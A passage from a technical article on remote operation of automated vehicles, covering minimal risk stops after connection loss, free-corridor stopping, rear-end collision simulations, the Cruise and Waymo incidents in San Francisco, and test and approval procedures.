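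They reject the two obvious solutions. If the site is within the ODD, as the manufacturer might argue, the ADS should be able to drive through it without a remote driver. If the site is outside the ODD, the remote driver is useful but has no backup, because relying on the ADS would mean trusting it with an emergency where it could not manage ordinary driving. Remote assistance doesn't avoid the problem, because an ADS that follows an operator's waypoints through the cones is still outside its ODD.

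The usual definitions offer little help here. Under J3016, an ADS performs a fallback after a failure or when it leaves its ODD, but this car had already left its ODD, with a person in charge, before the link was lost. Brettin and colleagues interpret the standard as assigning a lost link to a failure mitigation strategy, which doesn't count as reaching a minimal risk condition.

Their first argument is too strict, because an ADS may be able to stop safely in a place it can't drive through. For example, it may recognise cones and workers reliably but be unable to determine which of two openings to take. This still supports their proposal, which separates the ability to stop from the ability to continue and lets the manufacturer test each one independently.

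### Allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can stop

The proposal is a second ODD, for remote operation. A person may drive or assist the vehicle only in conditions where it can perform a minimal risk maneuver without the link. This creates three regions:

- In the ODD of the ADS, the vehicle drives itself and can stop itself.
- In the additional area that the remote operation ODD covers, a person drives or assists, and the vehicle can still stop itself.
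- Everywhere else, nobody should operate the vehicle remotely, however good the connection is.

If the link fails in the construction site, the stopping system detects the cones, the workers and the free space between them, and stops the car in that space. If the manufacturer has no system that can do this, the remote operator is not allowed to take the car into the site. The car has to wait at the first cone, take another route or be driven by someone in the driver's seat.

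Brettin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a highway where the speed limit is 80 km/h. The ADS can drive there in dry weather. The stopping system also works in rain, so a remote operator can take over when rain begins. Neither system works in snow, so an authority might permit the service in summer but not in winter.

The border needs as much attention as the area inside it. The system can hand control back to the ADS before the border, or start its maneuver while it can still complete it. But it can also fail to detect the border, and a remote driver can deliberately steer across it. The software should therefore monitor rain, speed and location itself and prevent the vehicle from continuing past the border, except in emergencies. Brettin and colleagues mention disaster rescue and immediate danger to a person as cases where leaving the area might reduce harm, though they think these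 need further study.

Driving more slowly is one way to enlarge the permitted area. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 8.7 m from 30 km/h but only about 1 m from 10 km/h. The stopping system therefore has to interpret far less of the site at the lower speed, and its mistakes do less damage. A company could begin with remote driving at walking pace among the cones and raise the speed limit as its stopping system improved.

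The main benefit of a vehicle that can stop safely without the network is that its safety case does not have to rely on the connection. Car makers assign each component an automotive safety integrity level, which determines how rigorously they have to develop it. A manufacturer would struggle to justify such a rating for a public mobile network. If the vehicle can stop safely on its own, a connection failure causes only delay and inconvenience, so ordinary quality management is enough for the link. The stricter requirements then apply to equipment that the manufacturer controls.

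Under this rule, remote operation no longer extends an ADS to every place the ADS can't handle, although that is often the reason for buying remote operation. The stopping system must cope with the same roadworks, rain or confusing markings that the ADS couldn't handle. Brettin and colleagues concede that a system able to do this is in effect Level 4, because no person is standing by to take over. They haven't built or tested such a system, and one of them works for Vay, which has an interest in the answer. The rule is convincing because it follows from the fact that links fail. How much territory remote operation can still add depends on how much easier it is to stop in a difficult place than to drive through it, and their article has no measurements of that.

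### Keeping a corridor free for the stop

In a simpler approach, the remote driver prepares the stop in advance. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich developed the free corridor, which Brettin and colleagues describe in a 2025 article. The station calculates the path the vehicle would follow if the link failed at that moment and draws it over the video. The driver has to keep that path clear. If the link fails, the vehicle follows the path and brakes to a stop. It needs to steer along the stored path, but it doesn't need to recognise what is in front of it.

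The corridor has to cover the distance the car travels while the picture is on its way to the screen, the distance during the timeout, and the braking distance:

$$L = v\,(t_{\text{picture}} + t_{\text{timeout}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With a picture delay of 0.2 seconds, close to the Luxembourg figure, and a timeout of half a second, the lengths are as follows.

| Speed | Braking at 6.5 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² | Braking at 2 m/s² |
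|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 m | 8 m | 12 m |
| 30 km/h | 11 m | 15 m | 23 m |
| 50 km/h | 25 m | 34 m | 58 m |

A real system would add a few metres for the brakes to build up force and for errors in position.

At 50 km/h and 4 m/s², the corridor is shorter than the 42.6 m that a remote driver needs for an ordinary stop with half a second of delay. A driver whose speed suits the visible road therefore keeps the corridor free of stationary objects with almost no extra effort. With braking at 2 m/s², the corridor becomes the stricter limit on speed. The designer again has to weigh the risk ahead against the risk behind. A long corridor forces the driver to go slowly and may be impossible to keep clear on a winding street with parked cars, while a short one requires braking hard when another vehicle may be following.

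The corridor is known to be free only at the moment the camera takes the picture. Suppose the car is driving through the construction site at 30 km/h, and a worker steps into the corridor 10 m ahead just as the link fails. The car travels 4.2 m during the half-second timeout, then brakes at 4 m/s² as planned and hits the worker at 17 km/h. A car that could detect the worker, react within the same half second and brake at 6.5 m/s² would stop half a metre short of the worker.

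The operator can't solve this by watching the edges more carefully. At 30 km/h, the car stops about 2.8 seconds after the picture is taken, and a pedestrian walks nearly 4 metres in that time. At 50 km/h, the figures are 4.2 seconds and almost 6 metres. Anyone on the pavement could enter the corridor before the car stops, and a person hidden behind a parked van doesn't appear in the picture. The method therefore suits a fenced depot much better than a street. On a street, it would be a useful addition to on-board obstacle detection because it gives the stopping system a path that a person has already checked.

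The ADS could also propose a fallback path for a remote assistant to approve in advance. Brettin and colleagues point out that this relies on the assistant to supervise the path and stop the vehicle if necessary, which is impossible once the link has failed.

### Releasing or recovering the stopped vehicle

After the car has stopped, it has to stay stopped. ISO includes this in the design as standstill management, the function that holds the vehicle in its minimal risk condition. In the 2023 text of UN Regulation No. 157, the lane-keeping system switches itself off at the end of the maneuver and the hazard lights stay on. The car may not move again without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after a new start of the engine or drive system. (A later amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as adopted, changed the wording about the system's status after such a restart.)

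Those rules assume that someone is in the driver's seat. For an empty car, the manual input has to come from a remote operator or a person sent to the scene. Brettin and colleagues report that German rules for autonomous vehicles require a remote operator to assess the situation after a minimal risk maneuver. The assessment should cover why the car stopped as well as its surroundings, because a link that dropped for two seconds may have recovered, while a brake fault will still be there when the video returns.

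Restoring the link is hazardous because an operator whose screen froze may still be pressing the accelerator, and old commands may still be held up in the network. The car should discard every command sent before the stop and accept new ones only after the operator has released the pedals, centred the wheel and confirmed that the video is current. It should then check the space around it with its own sensors and pull away slowly.

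A remote driver who was in control before a short interruption can do this quickly because they remember the scene. An assistant who receives the car as a new case first needs time to get oriented, which the earlier trials measured. If the ADS stopped because it had reached the edge of its ODD, releasing it in the same place does not help, and the car has to wait until conditions improve or someone drives it away.

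Remote release also depends on the connection whose loss may have caused the stop. A car that stops in a permanent dead spot, such as an underpass, can't receive the command to leave, and the next remotely driven car on the route may stop behind it for the same reason. A stopping system that can drive could use a coverage map to continue another 50 metres to a place that is safe to stop in and has coverage. A car that can only brake has to wait for a person. The operating plan therefore needs staff close enough to reach any point on the route, equipment to move a car whose brakes have locked without power, and a way for the police or fire service to move the car before staff arrive.

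## When stopping causes harm

A stopped car can't run into anything, but the driver behind may not brake in time, and the car may block an ambulance. The evidence on rear-end collisions comes mainly from a simulation, and the evidence on blocked streets mainly from San Francisco.

### Rear-end collisions after connection loss

Brettin and colleagues (2025) based their simulation on drone recordings of one straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit. Their software searched every video frame for a vehicle that was clearly following another, with no pedestrian or cyclist beside or between them. Each of the roughly 186,000 matches became a starting scene with the recorded speeds and gap. In every scene, the lead vehicle lost its link and immediately braked to a standstill at 3.41 m/s², about half as hard as a full emergency stop.

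They gave the following driver two alternative models. In the sudden braking model, the driver does nothing during the reaction time and then brakes steadily at 3.41 m/s². The intelligent driver model, which traffic researchers use to simulate traffic flow, continuously adjusts the acceleration:

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s_0 + vT + \dfrac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

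Here $s$ is the gap, $\Delta v$ the closing speed, $v_0$ the desired speed of 50 km/h, $s_0$ a minimum gap of 2 m and $T$ a desired time gap of 1.6 seconds. The driver accelerates at up to $a$ = 0.73 m/s² and prefers to brake at about $b$ = 1.67 m/s². The last term grows as the gap shrinks, which makes the driver brake. Brettin and colleagues delayed this response by the reaction time and capped the braking at 3.41 m/s². (Their article defines the symbol in place of $\Delta v$ as a distance, presumably a slip.)

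The table shows the percentage of scenes that ended in a collision. In the gentle version, the lead vehicle brakes at 1.71 m/s² and the follower can still brake at 3.41 m/s².

| Follower's reaction time | Firm stop, sudden braking model | Firm stop, intelligent driver model | Gentle stop, sudden braking model | Gentle stop, intelligent driver model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
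| 0.5 s | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 s | 8.1 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 s | 27.4 | 46.7 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| 2 s | 49.0 | 73.1 | 19.1 | 35.0 |
| 2.5 s | 65.1 | 86.1 | 37.4 | 82.6 |

The first column of results mostly reflects how closely people follow. Two cars that start at the same speed $v$ and brake equally hard have the same braking distance, but the follower first travels $v\,t_r$ during the reaction time $t_r$. The cars collide if the gap is shorter than that, so a driver who follows 1.5 seconds behind and takes two seconds to react will hit the car in front. About half of the scenes must have had time gaps under roughly two seconds.

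Harder braking by both cars changes little, for the same reason. When Brettin and colleagues let both cars brake at 6.5 m/s², with a one-second reaction time and the intelligent driver model, the collision rate was 10.25%, compared with 8.7% before.

The assumed reaction time matters far more. Brettin and colleagues cite an American study that used 2 seconds for the "overwhelming majority" of drivers, and an American road-design manual that uses 2.5 seconds. These values allow for slow drivers, so applying them to everyone probably overstates the danger. The "competent and careful" driver in UN Regulation No. 157 begins braking after 1.15 seconds. But the driver behind gets no warning of a lost link, so reactions may be slower than usual. The rate for a real mix of drivers is probably between the rows for 1 and 2 seconds, which is a wide range.

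### Why these rates are not risks per trip

Every scene in the simulation begins with a lost link and a vehicle close behind. To estimate how often a remotely driven car would actually cause such a crash, a company has to multiply three numbers:

$$\text{crashes per hour} = \text{stops per hour} \times \text{share with a close follower} \times \text{collision rate}.$$

Suppose a car makes one such stop every 100 hours and has a close follower a third of the time. It would cause a crash about every 3,750 hours at a collision rate of 8%, and about every 610 hours at 49%. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have a crash roughly every four days at the lower rate and more than one a day at the higher rate. These inputs are invented, but they show why the number of false stops matters as much as the braking.

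The 186,000 scenes also come from far fewer separate encounters. Even with no reaction time, 63 scenes ended in a collision, all involving the same pair of vehicles. Slower pairs stay in the drone's view longer, so they are counted more often. The results are therefore given to more decimal places than data from one road can support.

Some of the simulation's simplifications make the danger look greater than it is, because the following vehicle can't steer around the stopping car and has no automatic emergency braking. Others make it look smaller, because the simulation leaves out slippery roads and includes only cars and vans as followers.

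Brettin and colleagues point out that, under the usual severity scale, rear impacts above 4–10 km/h are assumed to cause some injury, although they did not simulate injuries themselves. If two cars are travelling at 30 km/h, 10 metres apart, and both brake at 3.41 m/s², a following driver who reacts after two seconds hits the stopped car at 24 km/h. If the follower is a heavy truck, the people in the car are in much greater danger. If the car is empty, there are no occupants to hurt, but the impact could still injure the truck driver or push the car onto the pavement.

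### How gentle braking moves the danger to the front

With a one-second reaction time, halving how hard the lead vehicle braked reduced the collision rate from 8–9% to about 1%, because a follower who can brake harder than the car ahead can make up for braking late. For two cars travelling at 30 km/h and a two-second reaction time, the gap needed to avoid a collision falls from 16.7 to 6.9 metres.

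But the lead car now takes 20 metres to stop instead of 10. If someone is standing 15 metres ahead when braking starts, a car that brakes firmly stops nearly five metres short of them, while one that brakes gently hits them at 15 km/h. The collision rates don't include these impacts because the simulation has nothing in front of the lead car, so a designer who relied on these results alone would always choose the gentlest stop.

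An ADS doesn't automatically remove the risk to vehicles behind the car, because UN Regulation No. 157 allows braking at up to 4 m/s² during a minimal risk maneuver, which is harder than the firm stop in the simulation. But an ADS that can detect obstacles has less need to brake that hard from the start.

### The Cruise car that moved again

Moving out of the lane after stopping can also do more harm than staying there. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

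Cruise told the federal road safety agency in its recall report that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. After a side collision, clearing the lane is usually sensible. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay in place after a similar crash. California's motor vehicle department had by then suspended the company's driverless permits. Brettin and colleagues cite the case as an example of how quickly a company can lose its permission to operate after a collision.

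The car made this second movement because it followed a general rule favoring the roadside over the traffic lane, not because of a lost connection or slow advice. The shoulder is the better place to end most minimal risk maneuvers. After a collision with a person, however, the car has to stay where it is until someone has established that nobody is under it, although this blocks the lane for some minutes. If the picture doesn't show the space under the car, a remote operator can't confirm that nobody is there, so someone at the scene may have to look.

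### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the answer before proceeding.

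*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The agency filed it jointly with the police, the fire department and the emergency managers. The timeline combines the two accounts.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cope without notable problems. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
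| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities are losing power. |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the normal level, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car on Grant Avenue blocks one of their units. |
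| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stuck cars. |

Using the commission's definition, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. That is an average of almost two per car and at least 53 hours of standing time. In more than 96% of the stops, the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest someone retrieved it. The company added that not every stop involved a dark signal, because ordinary congestion can also cause such stops, and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way.

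The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported at least 63 manual retrievals. It also reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, mistakenly counting stops as cars. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* correctly reports nearly 1,600 stoppages.

These counts don't show how long the stops lasted beyond the first two minutes or how many blocked a lane. The commission receives more detailed data, but Waymo treats it as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing in January, the company acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, but declined to say how many cars had stalled. Waymo released the figures above three weeks later.

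The city's records describe individual cases in detail but miss many others, since staff were busy with the emergency. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A Waymo car delayed one public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves, while the city found at least four such incidents.

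### Why the answers came too late

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, which led to delays. The cars' uncertainty therefore produced the requests, and too few staff were available to answer them quickly.

A simple calculation shows how suddenly such a backlog can form. Suppose $N$ cars share $c$ agents, each answer takes $s$ seconds, and a car drives for $Z$ seconds between receiving one answer and sending its next request. The agents can give at most $c/s$ answers a second, so the average time $W$ from request to answer must satisfy

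$$W \ge \frac{Ns}{c} - Z.$$

With 800 cars, 20 available agents and 20 seconds per answer, $Ns/c$ is 800 seconds. If each car needs help every 15 minutes, the agents have enough capacity. If each car needs help after five minutes of driving, the average wait is at least eight minutes, and if it needs help after two, the wait is at least eleven. Doubling the number of agents would cut these minimums to about two and five minutes. Waymo has not published the real inputs, but the calculation shows that enough agents for an ordinary day can be too few when every car meets the same problem.

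Emergency workers also had to wait when they tried to have cars moved. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers had little time to spare, because the emergency line received about 40% more calls than average that day.

Staff overload can't explain every case. The car at the substation was in the firefighters' way more than two and a half hours before the backlog began, by Waymo's account. The public record doesn't show why it had stopped there.

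Network failure is also a possible cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks. Neither Waymo nor the city attributes a stop to a lost connection in its filing, so the contribution of network failure is unknown. Onlookers cannot tell whether a stopped car is waiting for an overloaded agent or has lost its connection.

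### Why a reasonable stop becomes a blockade

Having a car wait two minutes for advice at a dark signal is a sensible precaution, but it delays the drivers behind. If ten cars a minute use that lane and can't pass, 20 cars will be queuing by the end of the wait. At seven metres per car, the queue is 140 metres long, enough to reach back through the previous junction on many city streets.

At a dark traffic signal, some human drivers go, some wave others through and some hesitate. Cars with the same software are likely to hesitate in the same circumstances, so one unusual event can stop many of them at once. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that the president of the local firefighters' union described a smaller version of this problem to city supervisors, saying that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights".

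The effect on an ambulance grows quickly with the number of stopped cars. Suppose a district has 1,000 blocks, an ambulance route covers 20 of them, and each stopped car closes one block. A single car stopped at a random place has a 2% chance of being on the route. With 60 cars, the chance that at least one is on the route is about 71%. The driver can go around a single closed block, but with 60 the detour may be closed too. On real streets the risk is lower in one respect, because an ambulance can often squeeze past a stopped car, but higher in another, because blocked streets tend to cluster where the emergency is.

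Robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis during the outage. A commentary by Stanford CIS points out that the cars may then have to move in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as independent. An agent may spend time helping the second car in a line even though that car can't move until the first has left.

The waiting cars also fell outside the requirements of ISO 23793-1, which doesn't count temporary stops as minimal risk maneuvers. This is harmless if the answer comes within 20 seconds, but after several minutes the car has in effect stopped in the lane without its software having selected that maneuver. A limit on the wait would help. After 30 seconds without an answer, for example, the car could turn into a side street or pull up at the curb if its sensors show that the way is clear.

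### The July 4 jams

On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic, mostly in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. KQED reports that more than 30 of them blocked the show's only parking area for hours. Small describes people stuck behind robotaxis for more than three hours, and KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* reports a standstill that lasted past 1:30 a.m.

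There is no official total of stranded cars comparable to the December count. *Executive Director's Report* (Chang, 2026) confirms that some ran out of battery power and needed towing. A stopped car with a flat battery is much harder to clear, because neither an agent nor the ADS can move it.

A stationary car uses little energy compared with a moving one. If its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kW, they use 9 kWh in a three-hour jam, or a tenth of a 90 kWh battery. On these assumptions, the cars that ran flat must already have been low on charge. A company can prevent this by keeping more charge in reserve before a big event and by withdrawing cars that are low on charge while traffic is still moving.

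Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" in a statement quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). But Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the cars had struggled with the growing traffic and crowds even before the fireworks, and that afterwards they sat motionless in travel lanes and brought traffic to a standstill.

Both can be true, since a stopped car is delayed by a jam and also makes it worse. Many other things went wrong that night. The bridge was closed, and Streetsblog SF's *Lack of Good Transit Is the Real Culprit* (2026) describes shuttles that turned riders away. Uber, a competitor, blamed obstructions by Waymo, but *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) also points to the large number of cars. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the jam would have lasted without the robotaxis.

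Many people lost cell phone service during the jam. Koopman told ABC7 that a car without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 cars at once. Both explanations fit what happened, but he was describing how such a system can fail and had no data from that night.

### Separating the causes

| | ADS uncertainty or error | Staff overload | Network failure |
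|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | The software misjudged the collision | No known role | No known role |
| Power outage, December 2025 | Cars asked for confirmation at dark signals | Waymo reports a backlog | Cellular outage reported, effect on the cars unknown |
| July 4 jams, 2026 | The mayor says the cars struggled with traffic and crowds | Possible, no figures published | Loss of phone service reported, effect on the cars unknown |

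Each cause needs a different remedy, such as a second modem for a car with no signal or more agents for a long queue. Neither remedy would have stopped the Cruise car from pulling over. Logs could separate the causes if they recorded when the car sent its request, when the request arrived, when an agent opened it and when the car received the answer.

Software that needs less remote help is less exposed to staff shortages and network failures. Reducing that need seems to be the most valuable improvement for events like the outage, provided the software's decisions to proceed are correct.

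### What the companies and the city changed

During the outage, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. The company has since added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also now mark a region as having a blackout so that the cars there send requests less often.

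The second change addresses the cause of the queue. A single signal that looks dark could have a failed lamp, or the camera could be wrong, but a signal that looks dark during a known blackout probably is dark, so the car has better grounds to treat the junction as a four-way stop without asking. The blackout region has to be marked accurately, because some signals inside it may still have power, and a car that can't see a working red light properly might proceed too readily.

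The blackout mark could not have helped much on July 4, when the main problem was traffic. A weakness of making fixes after each event is that they may not help in the next one. Waymo called the outage a novel challenge and told the commission that it raised no safety or reliability issues that needed to be addressed in the current rulemaking. San Francisco's agencies replied that widespread power failures, communications outages and earthquakes will happen, and that the companies should plan for them in proportion to the size of their fleets.

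The city has the stronger argument. Any event that stops many cars at once produces a queue of requests for help, so a company can rehearse its response even though the exact cause of the next event is hard to predict. For example, it can simulate 500 requests within five minutes while half the mobile network is down.

According to Chang, after July 4 Lurie asked the state for standards that would make companies demonstrate four abilities before operating at major events: keeping cars from getting stranded in travel lanes, adjusting operations in real time, keeping local agencies informed, and proving readiness through tests instead of live service. Waymo answered that it had successfully supported other large events, including World Cup games, and would keep working with the city. A congressman has also proposed federal standards (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

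For Fleet Week in October 2026, the city itself used a simpler remedy and kept Waymo and Zoox out of the Presidio and a large part of the waterfront, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*. Such a geofence prevents the cars from blocking streets in the restricted area, but it only works for events planned in advance, not for emergencies such as an earthquake.

Obstruction extends beyond these two days and also involves moving cars. In a July 8 letter to the industry, the head of the federal road safety agency described a pattern of driverless vehicles blocking ambulances and firefighters or driving into active emergency scenes, Chang reports. A rule that only required cars to stop less often would worsen the problem of cars driving into emergency scenes.

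### Stopping compared with driving on

For a remotely driven car with no ADS, the alternative to stopping is to continue blind. At 30 km/h, the 2° heading error from the earlier example takes the car out of its lane within about three seconds. It may then hit an oncoming car at a closing speed of 60 km/h. If the two cars have equal mass and stay together after the impact, each changes speed by 30 km/h. In the rear-end example above, where the follower hits the stopped car at 24 km/h, the change is 12 km/h. If a pedestrian were in the remotely driven car's path, it would hit them at 30 km/h.

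The blind car still has to stop at some point, so continuing doesn't remove the danger of being hit from behind. Brettin and colleagues consider driving on blind unreasonably risky because nobody is performing the driving task, and they reject hard braking because it would likely cause rear-end collisions. Their results support putting a better stopping system on board, but not leaving a car in motion with nobody driving.

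A car with a working ADS can still detect the road when it loses its link or waits too long for an answer, so it can compare stopping in the lane with driving slowly to a place where it blocks nobody. At a dark traffic signal, going risks a collision with cross traffic, which the sensors can partly check for. The danger of waiting depends on how many other cars are waiting and whether an ambulance needs the street, and a single car may not have that information. The company knows where its stopped cars are and could share this with the rest of the fleet, so that a car approaching a blocked street turns off before it joins the queue.

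## Testing the design and meeting the rules

An evaluator can check a company's claims about delay, lost links and overloaded staff by causing each problem on purpose. To judge the result, the evaluator needs a limit clear enough that two people measuring the same vehicle would agree on whether it passed.

The *Transmission line latency* requirement from VALU3S, a European research project on testing automated systems, sets such a limit for a remotely driven carriage tow truck. The truck weighs 1,890 kg and has a top speed of 5 km/h. Its video may be at most 200 ms late and its driving commands at most 50 ms. In one of the requirement's two tests, the evaluator injects delay up to these limits, and the truck must work normally. In the other, the evaluator injects far more, for example 500 ms for the video and 200 ms for the commands, and the truck must make a safety stop.

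The limits are strict for such a slow vehicle, which covers only 35 cm in the permitted 250 ms. The second test is less strict, because a truck that reacted only when the video was 400 ms late would still pass. The requirement also doesn't specify how soon the stop must begin or how far the truck may travel. An evaluator could address these weaknesses by repeating the test just above the limit, such as at 220 ms, and measuring how far the truck travels before it stops.

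### Six tests and what counts as a pass

The table applies this approach to a car that is allowed to drive through roadworks at up to 30 km/h under remote control. The assumed design has a delay limit of 250 ms and brakes at 4 m/s² after half a second without a link. The last two tests are for fleets whose ADS also takes advice. The numbers are examples, but a company should set its own before testing starts, or it may be tempted to choose limits that the car has already met.

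| Test | What the evaluator does | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Real route | Times the picture and the brakes on a moving car, at all hours and on many days | The 99th percentile of total delay is below 250 ms on every stretch |
| Delay and packet loss | Delays the signals in steps and drops packets in bursts | The car starts to stop within half a second of exceeding the limit |
| Link cut | Disconnects all modems at the worst moments | The car stops within 14 m, in a place the design allows |
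| Vehicle behind, pedestrian ahead | Adds soft targets on a test track | The car hits neither target, and the target behind doesn't hit the car |
| Stale or wrong advice | Replays old approvals and sends false answers | The car rejects every expired message and every path through a detected obstacle |
| Overload | Sends 500 requests in five minutes | No car waits in a traffic lane for more than 30 seconds if it has room to pull over |

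The Luxembourg research car would fail the first test, since its average delay is already twice the limit.

A steady delay is the easiest kind to handle, so the evaluator should also replay recordings of the worst minutes on the route, with sudden jumps in delay like the one in Minneapolis, and freeze the video while commands still get through. The remote operators should not know when the delay will change, and some of them should be newly qualified. Hans and Adamy's training data from Las Vegas showed that operators improve quickly, so a test with only experienced operators would reveal little about how a new one drives in the first few hundred kilometres.

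Any mobile link can fail, so every remotely driven vehicle needs the link-cut test. The difficulty is finding the worst moment to cut the link. Using the recorded positions of the car and the traffic around it, a computer can simulate a cut at every tenth of a second, or 12,000 cuts for a 20-minute trip, and rank the results by where the car stops and what it hits. The evaluator can then repeat the worst few dozen on a track. These are likely to include cuts at the start of a bend, at a railway crossing and in the middle of a lane change. Some cuts should come while the operator is accelerating.

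The same test should include both a vehicle behind and a pedestrian ahead. Otherwise, a car could pass a test with only the vehicle behind by always braking very gently, or one with only the pedestrian by always braking very hard. For example, the link could fail while the car is travelling at 30 km/h, just as a dummy pedestrian moves into its path 15 metres ahead. Another car is following 10 metres behind at the same speed and can brake at 6.5 m/s².

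- After the half-second timeout, the car has 10.8 metres left, so it has to brake at 3.2 m/s² or more to avoid the dummy.
- If the driver behind reacts in 1.5 seconds, the car can brake at up to 4.4 m/s² without causing a rear-end collision. The design's 4 m/s² passes.
- If the driver behind takes two seconds, the maximum falls to 2.9 m/s², and no fixed rate of braking avoids both collisions.

A car that detects the dummy on its own and starts braking after a quarter of a second needs to brake at only 2.7 m/s², so it can pass the test even with the slower driver behind.

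A test can require the car to reject all stale advice, because the car only has to compare the message's timestamp with its own clock. The evaluator can also reconnect the station while the operator is still pressing the accelerator, and the car should stay where it is. False answers need a different standard when the car can't check them. If an agent wrongly reports that a light is green, the car could reasonably pass by waiting for a second person to confirm it.

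In the overload test, 20 agents who take 20 seconds per answer can handle only 300 of the 500 requests in five minutes. The last car to ask waits 200 seconds. Every car that asks after about the first 45 seconds waits more than half a minute, so around 425 of the 500 have to find a place to pull over without help. The test therefore mostly checks what the cars do while they wait for an answer. The company would need 34 agents to keep up with the requests.

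The evaluator should also call the company as a firefighter would. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for test vehicles, sets a time limit for answering. Since July 1, 2026, a company applying to test driverless cars has had to certify that staff who know the car's situation will answer such calls within 30 seconds. It must also direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency message. During the San Francisco power outage, dispatchers who called Waymo waited far longer than 30 seconds.

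### How much failure-free driving is enough

Passing a test once shows that a car can succeed, but not how often it will fail. If failures occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the probability of seeing none in $d$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda d}$. To support the claim that the rate is below $\lambda$ with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%, which gives

$$d \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

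This is the rule of three used earlier for Vay's trips. A single failure increases the necessary distance by more than half.

| Claim: at most one failure per | Distance with no failure | Distance with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 30,000 km | 47,000 km |
| 1 million km | 3 million km | 4.7 million km |
| 100 million km | 300 million km | 470 million km |

A type of failure that never occurred in the 14,292 km that Hans and Adamy analyzed could still happen as often as once every 4,800 km.

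Legal minimums for test mileage have the same limitation. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, a company needs at least 100,000 test miles with a light vehicle before it can start a driverless commercial service in California. Driving that distance without a failure would support a claim of at most one failure per 33,000 miles. The requirement ensures that a company has some experience, but meeting it can't show that serious crashes are rare.

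Causing failures is much faster than waiting for them. Suppose a car loses its link once every 100 hours, and the company claims that the resulting stop goes wrong at most once in 1,000 times. To support this claim, the company needs about 3,000 successful stops in a row. Collecting them would take 300,000 hours on the road, but only 100 hours on a track where the link is cut every two minutes. Together, the two rates imply at most one bad stop per 100,000 hours, or per 3 million km at an average of 30 km/h. Supporting that figure through road driving alone would take 9 million km without a bad stop.

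The shortcut works only if the cuts on the track resemble those on the road. Three thousand cuts on the same dry, straight stretch are closer to one test than to 3,000 independent tests. The evaluator should take the speeds, bends, weather and traffic from the real route, and repeat at least the hardest cases after any change to the stopping software.

### Opening a new area

A car that passes on one route may fail on another, where the signal is weaker or the streets have no shoulder. Germany has a formal procedure for approving each new area. It is part of Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), the transport ministry's regulation on remote driving, known as StVFernLV. The procedure has the following main steps:

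1. The company maps every stretch of road, including speed limits, railway crossings, schools, hospitals and danger spots. It also documents the mobile coverage and bandwidth, and explains how it determined them.
2. The authority compares what the area demands with what the system can do, taking into account local weather such as fog and drifting snow.
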